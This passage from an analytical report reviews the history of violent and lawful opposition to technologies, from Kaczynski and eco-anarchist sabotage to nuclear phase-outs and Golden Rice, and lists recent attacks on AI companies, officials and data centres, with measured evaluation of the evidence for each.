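Kaczynski's bombings had no visible effect on the technology he hated and ended with his arrest, but his influence came later. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, a history from a security news outlet, quotes him as writing that only since 2011 had people been willing to put serious time into helping with his research. Also in 2011, Anders Breivik, who carried out that year's attacks in Norway, copied passages from Kaczynski's manifesto into his own.

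The Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front were loose networks with overlapping members. Technology was only one of their concerns, and they damaged property but tried not to hurt anyone. HSToday counts more than 189 acts of vandalism and arson by the two groups over three decades, with no deaths. Within six years they caused nearly $43 million of damage in the United States, including $12 million in a 1998 fire at the Vail ski resort in Colorado. The FBI's Operation Backfire broke up the most active cell after a former member secretly recorded his old associates, and in 2007 a court in Oregon sentenced ten people to between three and thirteen years. HSToday attributes much of the movement's decline to the crackdown after the September 11, 2001, attacks, but reports that a new generation with more violent rhetoric has appeared since the early 2010s.

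Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, founded in 1999, campaigned against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, by putting pressure on its banks, insurers, customers and suppliers. Much of this was lawful protest, but some supporters threatened employees of companies that did business with Huntingdon, and in 2001 attackers beat its managing director outside his home. Commercial banks withdrew, and the Bank of England had to give the company an account. In 2005 Parliament made it a specific offence to damage an animal research organisation by unlawfully interfering with its contracts. A jury in New Jersey convicted six American campaigners in 2006, and in 2009 an English court jailed seven people for between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. Huntingdon outlasted the campaign, which ended in 2014, and animal testing continued.

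Kaczynski's victims and the people targeted for doing business with Huntingdon had little control over what the attackers opposed. Attackers of technology and science therefore often blamed the wrong people long before algorithms could obscure who made a decision.

### Latin American eco-extremists and European anarchists

Individualists Tending Towards the Wild emerged in Mexico in 2011, when it mailed bombs to nanotechnology researchers. According to Lubrano, members killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico that year, and in 2017 sent a parcel bomb to the home of the head of Codelco, the Chilean copper company. The network spread to Argentina and Chile and claimed 48 attacks in all. HSToday notes that the group falsely took credit for several murders in the United States, so the true number may be lower.

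The group's first statements resembled Kaczynski's, but it soon gave up on any political goal and declared war on civilised humanity. Kaczynski disowned it in 2012, and other extremists had done the same by 2016. Nanotechnology research continued despite the attacks, and Lubrano finds that the group's activity has ebbed in recent years. Losing allies may have contributed, but according to HSToday, isolation made the remaining members more extreme, so the cause of the decline is unclear.

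European anarchists were active in the same decade. In 2012 the Informal Anarchist Federation wounded the chief executive of an Italian nuclear engineering group, and an Italian court later jailed two men for the attack. In 2022 anarchists near Grenoble, France, sabotaged the electricity supply of two firms, one of them a semiconductor maker. Lubrano reports that thousands of people and hundreds of businesses lost power. This kind of sabotage continues in several countries despite arrests.

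### Phone masts and a false rumour

In the spring of 2020 a rumour spread that 5G, the newest generation of mobile phone networks, caused Covid-19. Arsonists damaged phone masts in Europe, North America and Australasia, including dozens in Britain. Northumbria University's *Belief in 5G Covid-19 conspiracy theories linked to violence reveals Northumbria study* cites BBC reports that British telecoms engineers were harassed and threatened with murder. British officials warned that the fires had disrupted the emergency services. Courts jailed some of the arsonists, the attacks died out within months, and telecoms companies went on building 5G networks.

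Jolley and Paterson (2020), in *Pylons ablaze*, surveyed 601 people in Britain on 10 April 2020, during this wave. They asked how strongly people believed the rumour, showed them a short news report about burning masts, and asked whether the fires were justified and whether they might do something similar. People who believed the rumour more strongly were more likely to call the fires justified, with a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with willingness to take part was weaker, at 0.31.

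Almost nobody in the sample supported violence, however. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 1.72 for how justified the fires were and 1.23 for willingness to act. When Jolley and Paterson asked about a wider list of violent responses, average willingness was 1.04, close to the lowest possible score. Believers in the rumour were no more favourable than others to violence in general, and their approval was limited to violence against what they thought was making people ill.

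Jolley and Paterson conclude that anger explains the link between belief in the rumour and support for violence, especially among people with paranoid tendencies, but by their own figures anger seems to explain little of it. Belief had a total effect of 0.44 on calling the fires justified, and only 0.01 of that went through anger. They measured how angry people felt at that moment, and suggest that anger at a particular group might matter more. Because everyone answered only once, we can't tell from the survey whether the rumour made people approve of arson or whether people who already resented the masts found the rumour attractive. The respondents were also volunteers from an online panel, nearly three-quarters of them women, and there is no reason to think any of them had burned a mast.

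### Technologies that met little violence

Anyone who collects only attacks on technology will conclude that technology provokes attacks. The Swing study avoids this problem for one machine in one country, because it compares parishes that had unrest with parishes that had none. For technology in general, the obvious check is to look at inventions that displaced or frightened many people without much violence.

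Telephone companies spent several decades replacing operators with automatic exchanges. In the United States in the 1920s, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women, and hardly anyone attacked an exchange. Caprettini and Voth suggest that such later changes provoked fewer attacks than threshing machines because they came gradually, affected a small share of workers, and often increased the demand for skilled labour. Threshing machines quickly removed the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the new work went to horses, women and boys. This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be tested with their data, which cover only the 1830s.

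The shipping container eliminated most dock work within a generation. On the American Pacific coast, the dockers' union agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanise in return for guaranteed pay and money for early retirement. Disputes over containers elsewhere led to long strikes but little sabotage. The dockers had a legal union that employers could not ignore, while the croppers of 1812 had no legal way to make mill owners negotiate.

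The mechanical cotton picker displaced far more people. It replaced hand picking in the American South from the 1940s to the 1960s, and millions of farm workers left for the cities, where wages were usually higher. That fits the finding that machines caused fewer riots near manufacturing towns. But many of the displaced workers were Black and lived where protest could get them killed, so their lack of violence is poor evidence that they were content.

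Fear of nuclear war is the best comparison for fear of extinction from AI. Hundreds of millions of people had good reason to think that such a war could kill them. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York for disarmament. A few activists broke the law, including eight who hammered on missile parts at a Pennsylvania factory in 1980, but campaigners very rarely attacked the people who built the weapons. Religious and pacifist leaders had made nonviolence a principle of the movement. Soldiers also guarded the weapons, and governments were negotiating treaties, which gave protesters something to demand.

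These comparisons are as hand-picked as the violent cases, and nobody has compiled a complete list of disruptive technologies and how people reacted to each. They still rule out some simple explanations. Neither mass job loss nor a reasonable fear of mass death reliably led to attacks. Attacks also followed from both true and false beliefs, since the Luddites were right about the power loom and the people who burned phone masts were wrong about 5G.

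### What carries over to AI

The finding about alternative work is the most useful for understanding reactions to AI. If the Swing result holds more widely, the danger depends less on how many jobs AI replaces than on how quickly it replaces them and whether people can find other work nearby. The comparison with telephone operators would be much less reassuring if AI replaced clerks, programmers and designers in the same few years instead of changing one occupation at a time, because displaced workers could no longer find work by changing trades. However, collective violence may be harder to organise among office workers, because they are spread across many towns and industries and few live in villages where everyone has lost the same winter wage.

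The Luddites had so much local support that a £2,000 reward fund in Nottingham produced almost no informants, and it took thousands of troops to stop them. Individuals and small cells were easier to stop once somebody close to them talked, as Kaczynski's brother did. Attackers who cite AI have so far also been individuals and small cells, so their campaigns are more likely to end this way. The pattern also suggests that a campaign may continue to influence people after an arrest ends it.

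Other parts of the historical record apply poorly to AI. Unions were illegal in England in 1812, and hardly any labourer could vote. Opponents of AI in democracies have courts, unions, elections and planning hearings, even if they find them slow. Luddites could also rid a village of a machine for months by smashing it, but sabotage is unlikely to remove an AI model, because it is a file that its owner can copy to another building.

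History also provides little evidence about people who turn violent because they fear one technology will cause human extinction. The Luddites and the Swing rioters wanted their wages back, Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society for the sake of human freedom, and the Latin American eco-extremists did not want to save humanity. The disarmament movement did fear extinction and stayed peaceful, but its members were trying to persuade governments that had already begun to negotiate, while opponents of advanced AI do not yet have a comparable treaty to demand.

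## What earlier public alarms cost, and what they prevented

Machine-breakers and bombers rarely stopped the technologies they attacked. Lawful public alarm has had more effect, because voters and campaigners can persuade a government to close power stations or keep a crop off the market. Economists have tried to measure what some of these decisions cost, for example by modelling what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. The harm an alarm prevented is harder to count, because accidents that never happened leave no records.

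### Germany's reactors

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power over the following weeks. Within days of the accident, the German government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline, and it never restarted them. It then decided to close the rest by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. According to *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, the government made no cost-benefit assessment and expected the public to welcome the decision.

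Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of the closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning program on about 4.5 million records of how hard each power plant ran in a given hour, along with demand, weather, fuel prices and the availability of other plants. The program then estimated every plant's output twice, first under actual conditions and then as if the ten reactors closed by 2017 had kept running at 80 percent of capacity, leaving less demand for other plants to meet. The difference is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

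Nuclear output was 38 percent lower than it would have been. Hard coal plants filled more than half the gap, and imports and gas filled most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the deaths. They estimate that avoiding accidents and nuclear waste saved $0.2 billion a year.

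These figures are uncertain, and the method gives no conventional margin of error. When the economists used readings from air pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the estimated cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion, but this check covered fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. In the later journal version, Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

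They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to pay for itself. They assumed that it brought each closure forward by ten years, which at $12 billion a year adds up to about $250 billion between 2011 and 2032. The highest estimate of the Fukushima accident's cost is about $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale during those 21 years. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has an even chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its chance over 21 years works out at about 1 percent or less. Even with the lowest published cost of the phase-out, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance is roughly 10 percent, so the estimates would have to be far off for the phase-out to break even.

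It is less clear how much of this cost to blame on the panic of 2011. An earlier German government had agreed around 2000 to close every reactor by about 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had extended their lives only recently before the accident. Under the older plan, some of the reactors would have closed during the 2010s anyway. The deaths also resulted from Germany's choice to close nuclear plants before coal plants.

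*Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) gives several reasons why 81 percent of Germans still supported the phase-out in 2015. An anti-nuclear movement had existed since the 1970s, and many people remembered the fear that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Nuclear accidents are also easy to see, while nobody can tell which deaths from lung or heart disease a particular coal plant caused. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates 24,000 premature deaths from the phase-out, but the group campaigns for nuclear power and its total covers more years and more closures.

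### Japan's shutdown

Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the accident. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied whether the higher electricity prices that followed had killed people. They used regional differences in the size and timing of price increases, whereas Jarvis and colleagues simulated a Germany with working reactors. Regulators had to approve each increase, and regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power generally had larger ones. Between January 2011 and December 2014, the price rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region and by 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power.

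The economists combined monthly electricity prices, temperatures and deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Households used less electricity a month or two after a price rise, especially in winter, and cold months became deadlier where electricity had become more expensive. The economists attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices, or more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way. For comparison, they cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they add that the evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths.

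From this they infer that the shutdown did more harm than good. That does not follow directly, because closing reactors in 2012 could not save anyone from the 2011 accident. The deaths should be compared with those from future accidents that the shutdown may have prevented. Still, 4,500 deaths exceed the combined toll of the radiation and the evacuation, so by this measure the shutdown would have done more harm than good even if it had certainly prevented a second accident like Fukushima. It might have done more good than harm if the next accident had been far worse. In 2011 the wind carried most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific, and in a worst-case scenario that Japanese officials drew up during the crisis, people as far away as Tokyo would have left their homes. The shutdown was also not the only reason for higher prices. Oil was expensive in 2012, prices rose in Okinawa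 even though it had no reactors, and the tsunami had destroyed part of Japan's nuclear capacity.

The government also asked people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka 2023) compares regions and periods with different saving targets and finds that the campaigns raised mortality, mainly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The Japan Times (2023) reports the study's estimate of about 7,710 premature deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues found most of the harm in the cold and little in the heat, but they studied electricity prices rather than official appeals, so both effects may be real. If He and Tanaka are right, Japan could have kept its reactors closed and still avoided many deaths by telling elderly people to leave the air conditioning on.

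### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Greenpeace and other environmental groups have opposed the crop for two decades.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India over a decade. They started from an earlier study's estimate that India loses 2.3 million healthy life-years each year to vitamin A deficiency, through blindness and illness as well as early death. Under that study's pessimistic assumptions, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of these a year, or around 9 percent. They assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002 and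 multiplied the yearly savings by ten to get 2.0 million, then gave less weight to later years, which reduced the total to 1.4 million.

They then reasoned that a government refusing such a benefit must have seen some other cost, which they calculated had to be at least $1.7 billion to justify waiting. In their model, the government fears a harm that it could not undo, and waiting may reveal that the fear is unfounded. Each dollar of feared harm therefore counts as much as about $1.63 of ordinary cost with their numbers. This weight grows when the government expects an answer soon, so opponents gain most by raising new objections just before a decision.

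The model assumes that opposition caused the delay. From that assumption it calculates how large the government's worries must have been, but it cannot test whether those worries held the rice back. Stone and Glover's *Disembedding grain* attributes the delay to the difficulty of crossing the rice into varieties that grow well in the Philippines. Washington University in St. Louis (2016), where Stone worked, reports that he and Glover found little evidence that activists were responsible, because the rice had not succeeded in test plots. The Ecologist's *Golden rice* reports that seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 2001, and that after 14 years of breeding the best varieties still yielded less than the same rice without the added trait.

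The 2002 starting date is the weakest part of the estimate. In *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020), Stone and Glover call that date "silly" and point out that in 2017 the rice institute itself said the crop still needed suitable varieties, regulatory approval and evidence that it improved people's health. Developers did not announce the version with much more beta-carotene until 2005. Wesseler and Zilberman had already argued that regulation was the main obstacle, and strict rules did slow both the breeding work and the final approval. Activists also tore up a trial plot in 2013. But if opposition explains two of the ten years, the loss is about 400,000 life-years, which is still very large but far below 1.4 million.

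The effect of opposition to Golden Rice became clearer once the crop was ready to grow. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024 after a petition by farmers and activists. We don't know how much the rice would have achieved there, but the breeding difficulties no longer explain why farmers are not growing it.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until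 the danger was assessed. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded.

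National safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research did not satisfy the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a secure laboratory for such work. In July 1976 the council called a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. It also set up a review board of residents, among them an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After months of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed with a few safeguards beyond the national ones, and the council wrote them into law in February 1977.

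Experiments on animals suggested that the danger was much smaller than Berg's group had feared, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines from 1979. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The alarm delayed some researchers by a year or two and may have prevented no harm, but it was a sensible response to what biologists knew in 1974. The delay was short because the people who raised the alarm also designed a way to end it.

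Several conditions made this easier than it would be for most technologies. Few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on public grants, and hardly any company had a product to sell yet. Researchers could also test for the feared harm in mice. But the rules constrained only people willing to follow them, and in the same years the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that used the new genetics.

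### Leaded petrol

The alarm over leaded petrol also led to a pause, a conference and a committee, but the committee cleared a product that was poisoning people. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because the lead additive made engines run more smoothly. In October 1924 five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference. There, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, and Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial disease, warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. The committee, which had about seven months to study the question, found no good reason for a ban and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926.

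Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded, was the leading expert on the subject for most of the next four decades. American regulators did not start removing the lead until the 1970s. The average level of lead in Americans' blood then fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990, mostly because of the change in petrol, though manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans. The sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels as young children, with a combined loss of 824 million IQ points. They made the estimate by applying results from smaller studies to the whole population. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that removing most of the lead remaining in petrol would cost refiners about $600 million in the first year, and that the benefits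 would be more than ten times as large.

The critics of 1925 were right, but policy didn't reflect their warning for about fifty years. The warning was harder to check than Berg's because lead mostly harms children, and gradually, while the committee had a few months and examined adult workers. The companies also had a profitable product to protect, and the critics had to prove that it was harmful, whereas the biologists in 1974 accepted restrictions until they could show that their work was safe.

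### Weighing overreaction against underreaction

Germany gave up too much to avoid a small risk, and the United States accepted far too much harm to keep a cheap additive. The same calculation applies to both. Suppose a government can eliminate a danger by restricting a technology at a cost of $10 billion, and the harm would do $200 billion in damage if it occurred. Restriction is worthwhile if the chance of harm without it is above 5 percent, because 5 percent of $200 billion is $10 billion.

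The difficulty is that experts often disagree about the chance. Suppose that one group puts it at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, and that the government has no idea which is right. It could also pause for a year at a cost of $1 billion, find out who is right, and then decide. The expected cost of each choice, in billions of dollars, is:

| Choice | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 20% | Average |
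|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 40 | 21 |
| Pause, then decide | 3 | 11 | 7 |

Overreacting wastes $8 billion in this example, and underreacting wastes $30 billion. The government should therefore choose restriction over inaction if it thinks the pessimists have more than about a one-in-five chance of being right. A pause is better than either, but only if it produces the right answer, as the 1974 pause did. The 1925 pause ended in false reassurance, which in this example would cost $1 billion for the pause and then the full $40 billion. A pause that never ends keeps a useful product off the market, and the losses grow every year.

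The result depends on the numbers, and people usually disagree about them when they disagree about a technology. If restriction cost $50 billion, the government should do nothing even if it were sure the pessimists were right.

### When the harm is extinction

In every case so far, people could correct the mistake afterwards. Regulators removed lead from petrol after scientists had measured the damage. Germany could build new power stations, and a county that blocks a data centre can approve one later. Human extinction would leave nobody to notice the mistake, so a government cannot wait for proof before responding.

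The break-even point also depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose that limits on advanced AI delayed new medicines and a million people died as a result, far more than in any estimate for Germany or Japan. About eight billion people are alive, so the limits would still save more lives than they took, on average, if they lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Counting people not yet born would make the required reduction smaller. Someone can reject the limits on these grounds if they think the danger is far below one in 8,000, but not merely because they think catastrophe is unlikely.

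This reasoning can justify almost anything, which is a good reason to distrust it. Wesseler and Zilberman repeat an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A different, jealous god might exist and punish that belief, so the same argument supports opposite actions. Limits on AI can likewise carry a small chance of disaster, since they might push the work towards less careful developers or a secret state programme, or delay defences against a pandemic. The case for a particular measure depends on how much it raises or lowers the total risk.

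## Attacks and threats against AI companies, officials and data centres

Most people who fear AI want governments to act, for example by passing a law, signing a treaty or refusing a planning permit. A few have turned to arson, gunfire or explosives.

The strength of the evidence about these attacks varies considerably. An anonymous group can claim responsibility for a fire that somebody else lit, police can arrest the wrong person, and prosecutors can misjudge a motive. A guilty plea or verdict establishes who carried out an attack but often not why. In the table, "claimed" means a group published a statement taking responsibility, and "charged" means prosecutors have accused somebody but no court has decided the case.

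| Date | Place | Target | Stated motive | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Grünheide, Germany | Power supply of Tesla's car factory | Environmental damage, exploitation of workers | Claimed by the Vulkangruppe |
| Spring 2025 | Several European cities | Tesla dealerships | Surveillance, environmental damage | Anarchists published the call to attack |
| 28 April 2025 | Mesa, Arizona | Tesla dealership | Not established | Guilty plea, five years in prison |
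| September 2025 | Berlin | Power pylons near a technology park | Opposition to technology and arms firms | Claimed by anarchists |
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Building site of an AI data centre | Surveillance, the war in Gaza | Claimed by anarchists |
| January 2026 | Berlin | Power cables | Fossil fuels, data centres' use of electricity | Claimed by the Vulkangruppe |
| 3 April 2026 | Rome | Alleged plans for terrorism | Return to a pre-industrial life | Arrest |
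| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | Home of Councilman Ron Gibson | A note reading "No Data Centers" | No court finding |
| 6–7 April 2026 | Pisa, Italy, and around Bourges, France | Research building site; power supply of arms factories | Links between research and war | Claimed by anarchists |
| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | Home of Sam Altman and OpenAI's headquarters | Danger of human extinction | Charged; not guilty plea in state court |
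| 21 June 2026 | Mesa, Arizona | Substation that feeds a data centre | Not established | Charged |

Six of the eleven entries are based on statements that anarchists published, and four on statements by police and prosecutors. The only court finding concerns an arson at a car dealership.

### Sabotage in Europe

The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") began attacking German infrastructure in 2011, long before most people worried about AI. Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks, including some on railways and power lines. One attack stopped production at Tesla's Grünheide factory for several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

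Other anarchist cells chose similar targets. In September 2025 one burned pylons that supplied the Adlershof technology park in Berlin. Tens of thousands of households lost power, some for days, and the damage came to tens of millions of euros. On the night of 6 April 2026 cells set fires at a technology centre that the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, was building, and at electrical installations that supply arms factories around the French town of Bourges. Both groups objected to the use of research and technology for war.

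The arson at Meudon, near Paris, has the most direct connection with AI. The attackers set fire to the construction site of an "Artificial Intelligence Campus" belonging to Equinix, an American data centre company. They accused Equinix of working with military contractors that develop AI for surveillance and for weapons used in Gaza. Their complaint was about how governments use AI and did not depend on believing that AI might escape human control.

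These groups would probably have attacked something even without AI chatbots, since the Vulkangruppe had been burning cables for more than a decade. Fear of AI may have influenced which building they chose, as it seems to have done at Meudon, but the claims of responsibility are weak evidence that it increased the total amount of sabotage. The name on a claim is also weak evidence of who carried out the attack, because anybody can sign a statement "Vulkangruppe", and eco-extremists in Mexico have claimed murders they did not commit.

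The table omits two borderline European cases. In July 2024 saboteurs damaged high-speed railway lines on the day the Paris Olympics opened, disrupting the journeys of about 800,000 passengers. An email sent some days later called the games a "testing ground" for mass policing. Lubrano suggests that the writers may have meant AI surveillance, because the French authorities used it at the games, but this is a guess. In May 2025 arsonists cut power to about 160,000 homes during the Cannes Film Festival. Their statement mentioned local technology factories as well as the festival, but AI was only one of many things they opposed.

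Attacks on infrastructure seldom injure anyone, as Lubrano points out, but in European cases they have disrupted the public far more than the companies the attackers named.

### The campaign against Tesla

Attackers hit Tesla in Frankfurt in 2023 and at Grünheide in 2024. In spring 2025, anarchist blogs circulated a call titled "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla", and fires followed at dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. The anarchists described Tesla as a surveillance company that passed off environmental damage as green innovation. At the same time, the lawful Tesla Takedown movement was protesting outside showrooms against Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, over his work for the Trump administration. Lubrano thinks the overlap blurred the line between the anarchist campaign and the lawful protests.

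Most of the anger behind the 2025 attacks on Tesla was about Musk's politics, though the attacks could be called anti-AI because Tesla sells driver-assistance software and Musk owned a separate AI company. Counting them would make 2025 look like a year of intense violence against AI rather than a quiet one.

The table's one conviction came from the American part of the campaign. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Mesa Man Indicted for Torching Tesla Property*, prosecutors accused Ian Moses, a 35-year-old from Mesa, of setting fire to a Tesla dealership there shortly before two in the morning on 28 April 2025. Moses pleaded guilty to all five counts that October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Mesa Man Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge gave him 60 months, the shortest sentence the law allowed, followed by three years of supervision. The offence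 is maliciously damaging property by fire, which does not require prosecutors to prove motive, so the case is one of the least informative about why the attacks happened.

### Eight days in April 2026

On 3 April Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on suspicion of preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Theodore Kaczynski. According to Lubrano, he ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled with more than 200,000 followers, and allegedly used it to spread instructions for making weapons and to encourage attacks on major institutions. He was an anarcho-primitivist, meaning he wanted people to abandon industrial society and live as they did before it. AI would be one of many targets for someone with that aim. The number of followers is alarming, but it does not measure support for violence, because people follow accounts for many reasons.

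Three days later Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre in his district, woke after midnight to find that somebody had fired 13 rounds into his home. *Beyond Misuse* adds that the note was under his doormat. The note makes this the clearest case of violence over a data centre, but the public knows almost nothing about the person responsible, including whether he or she lived nearby, had attended a meeting, or cared about AI. Somebody with the usual complaints about water and noise might object to a chemical plant for the same reasons.

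Courthouse News reports that federal prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home at around 3.30 a.m. on 10 April. In its criminal complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) alleges that he threw the device at two neighbouring houses with the same owner and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Rodriguez reports for the Associated Press that an outside gate caught fire and that the man reached OpenAI's offices, about three miles away, within an hour. Prosecutors also say that Moreno-Gama told security guards he wanted to kill everyone in the building, and that he was carrying the names and addresses of AI executives.

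He is charged in federal court with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). American law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so the second charge does not mean that he had a gun. He is also charged in state court with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty to both on 5 May.

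Much of the state case depends on whether he meant to kill anyone. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas for that purpose. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and noted that nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward also says he was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a hearing on 8 July, where the court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant has treatment. The defence was not asking for diversion at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

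A person can be psychotic and also have a political motive. Someone who is seriously ill may take the content of his fears from public debate and may write a coherent manifesto. The court may have to decide how much illness and political motive each contributed to the defendant's intent. Until it does, nobody should treat the case as proof that fear of extinction leads to violence, or that it doesn't.

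The idea of attacking an executive came from outside the debate over AI, however. In a podcast interview months earlier, Moreno-Gama had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) quotes online comments sympathetic to the Altman attack, including one saying that it should happen every night, and fears that this case could inspire others as Mangione's did.

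### A substation in Mesa

In November 2026 a grand jury in Arizona indicted Xander McLendon, aged 23, over an explosion and fire on 21 June at a substation in Mesa owned by the Salt River Project, a local electrical utility. Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, reports that he faces five felony charges and that the substation supplies a nearby data centre. Authorities say he brought a homemade explosive (Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) lists the charges as arson, burglary, weapons offences and criminal damage, and reports that he injured himself.

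None of those charges concerns AI. The substation feeds a data centre, but people also attack substations for other reasons. In December 2022 somebody shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to about 45,000 customers. The motive is still unknown. In 2025 a federal judge sentenced Brandon Russell, a neo-Nazi leader, to 20 years in prison for plotting to attack substations around Baltimore in the hope of causing social collapse. The motive in the Mesa case may have been hostility to AI, a wish to damage the power grid, or something more personal. A trial may bring out evidence of what the accused wrote or said, which would settle the question.

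The case also illustrates a bias in news reporting. Before data centres became a political issue, a reporter covering a substation fire had little reason to mention which customers the substation served. Reporters now mention the data centre near the top of the story, so incidents can start to look like anti-AI attacks without any change in what attackers do.

### Threats, arrests and damaged cars

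Threats are far more common than attacks. The Soufan Center surveyed online discussion in early 2026 and found an increase in direct threats against people whom the writers held responsible for AI, and against policymakers and companies involved in new data centres. The most frequent threat was to sabotage an existing or planned data centre. However, discussion of data centres also grew enormously in the same months, so the number of threats could have risen even if people were no more hostile on average. A count of threats per thousand comments would be more useful.

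A threat can be frightening and disruptive even if no attack follows. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a report that a man once involved with a protest group intended to hurt staff there. No attack took place that day.

Local officials have less protection than OpenAI, which can afford guards. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against officials and arrests of residents at public meetings as opposition to data centres has spread across the United States. Threats and arrests should be counted separately, because threatening to hurt a councillor is a crime in itself, whereas police may remove someone from a meeting for shouting or refusing to give up the microphone. An arrest at a meeting may even be a sign that officials are closing a lawful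 channel for opposition, which would make violence more likely according to Veilleux-Lepage's theory.

Some specialists partly blame AI companies, according to *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026). They think people can become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives. That would fit the same theory, since people are unlikely to petition against something they believe is inevitable. But this is the opinion of extremism researchers, and the attackers' own words support it only in part. The alleged manifesto in the Altman case was about extinction, a danger that many AI executives have also described.

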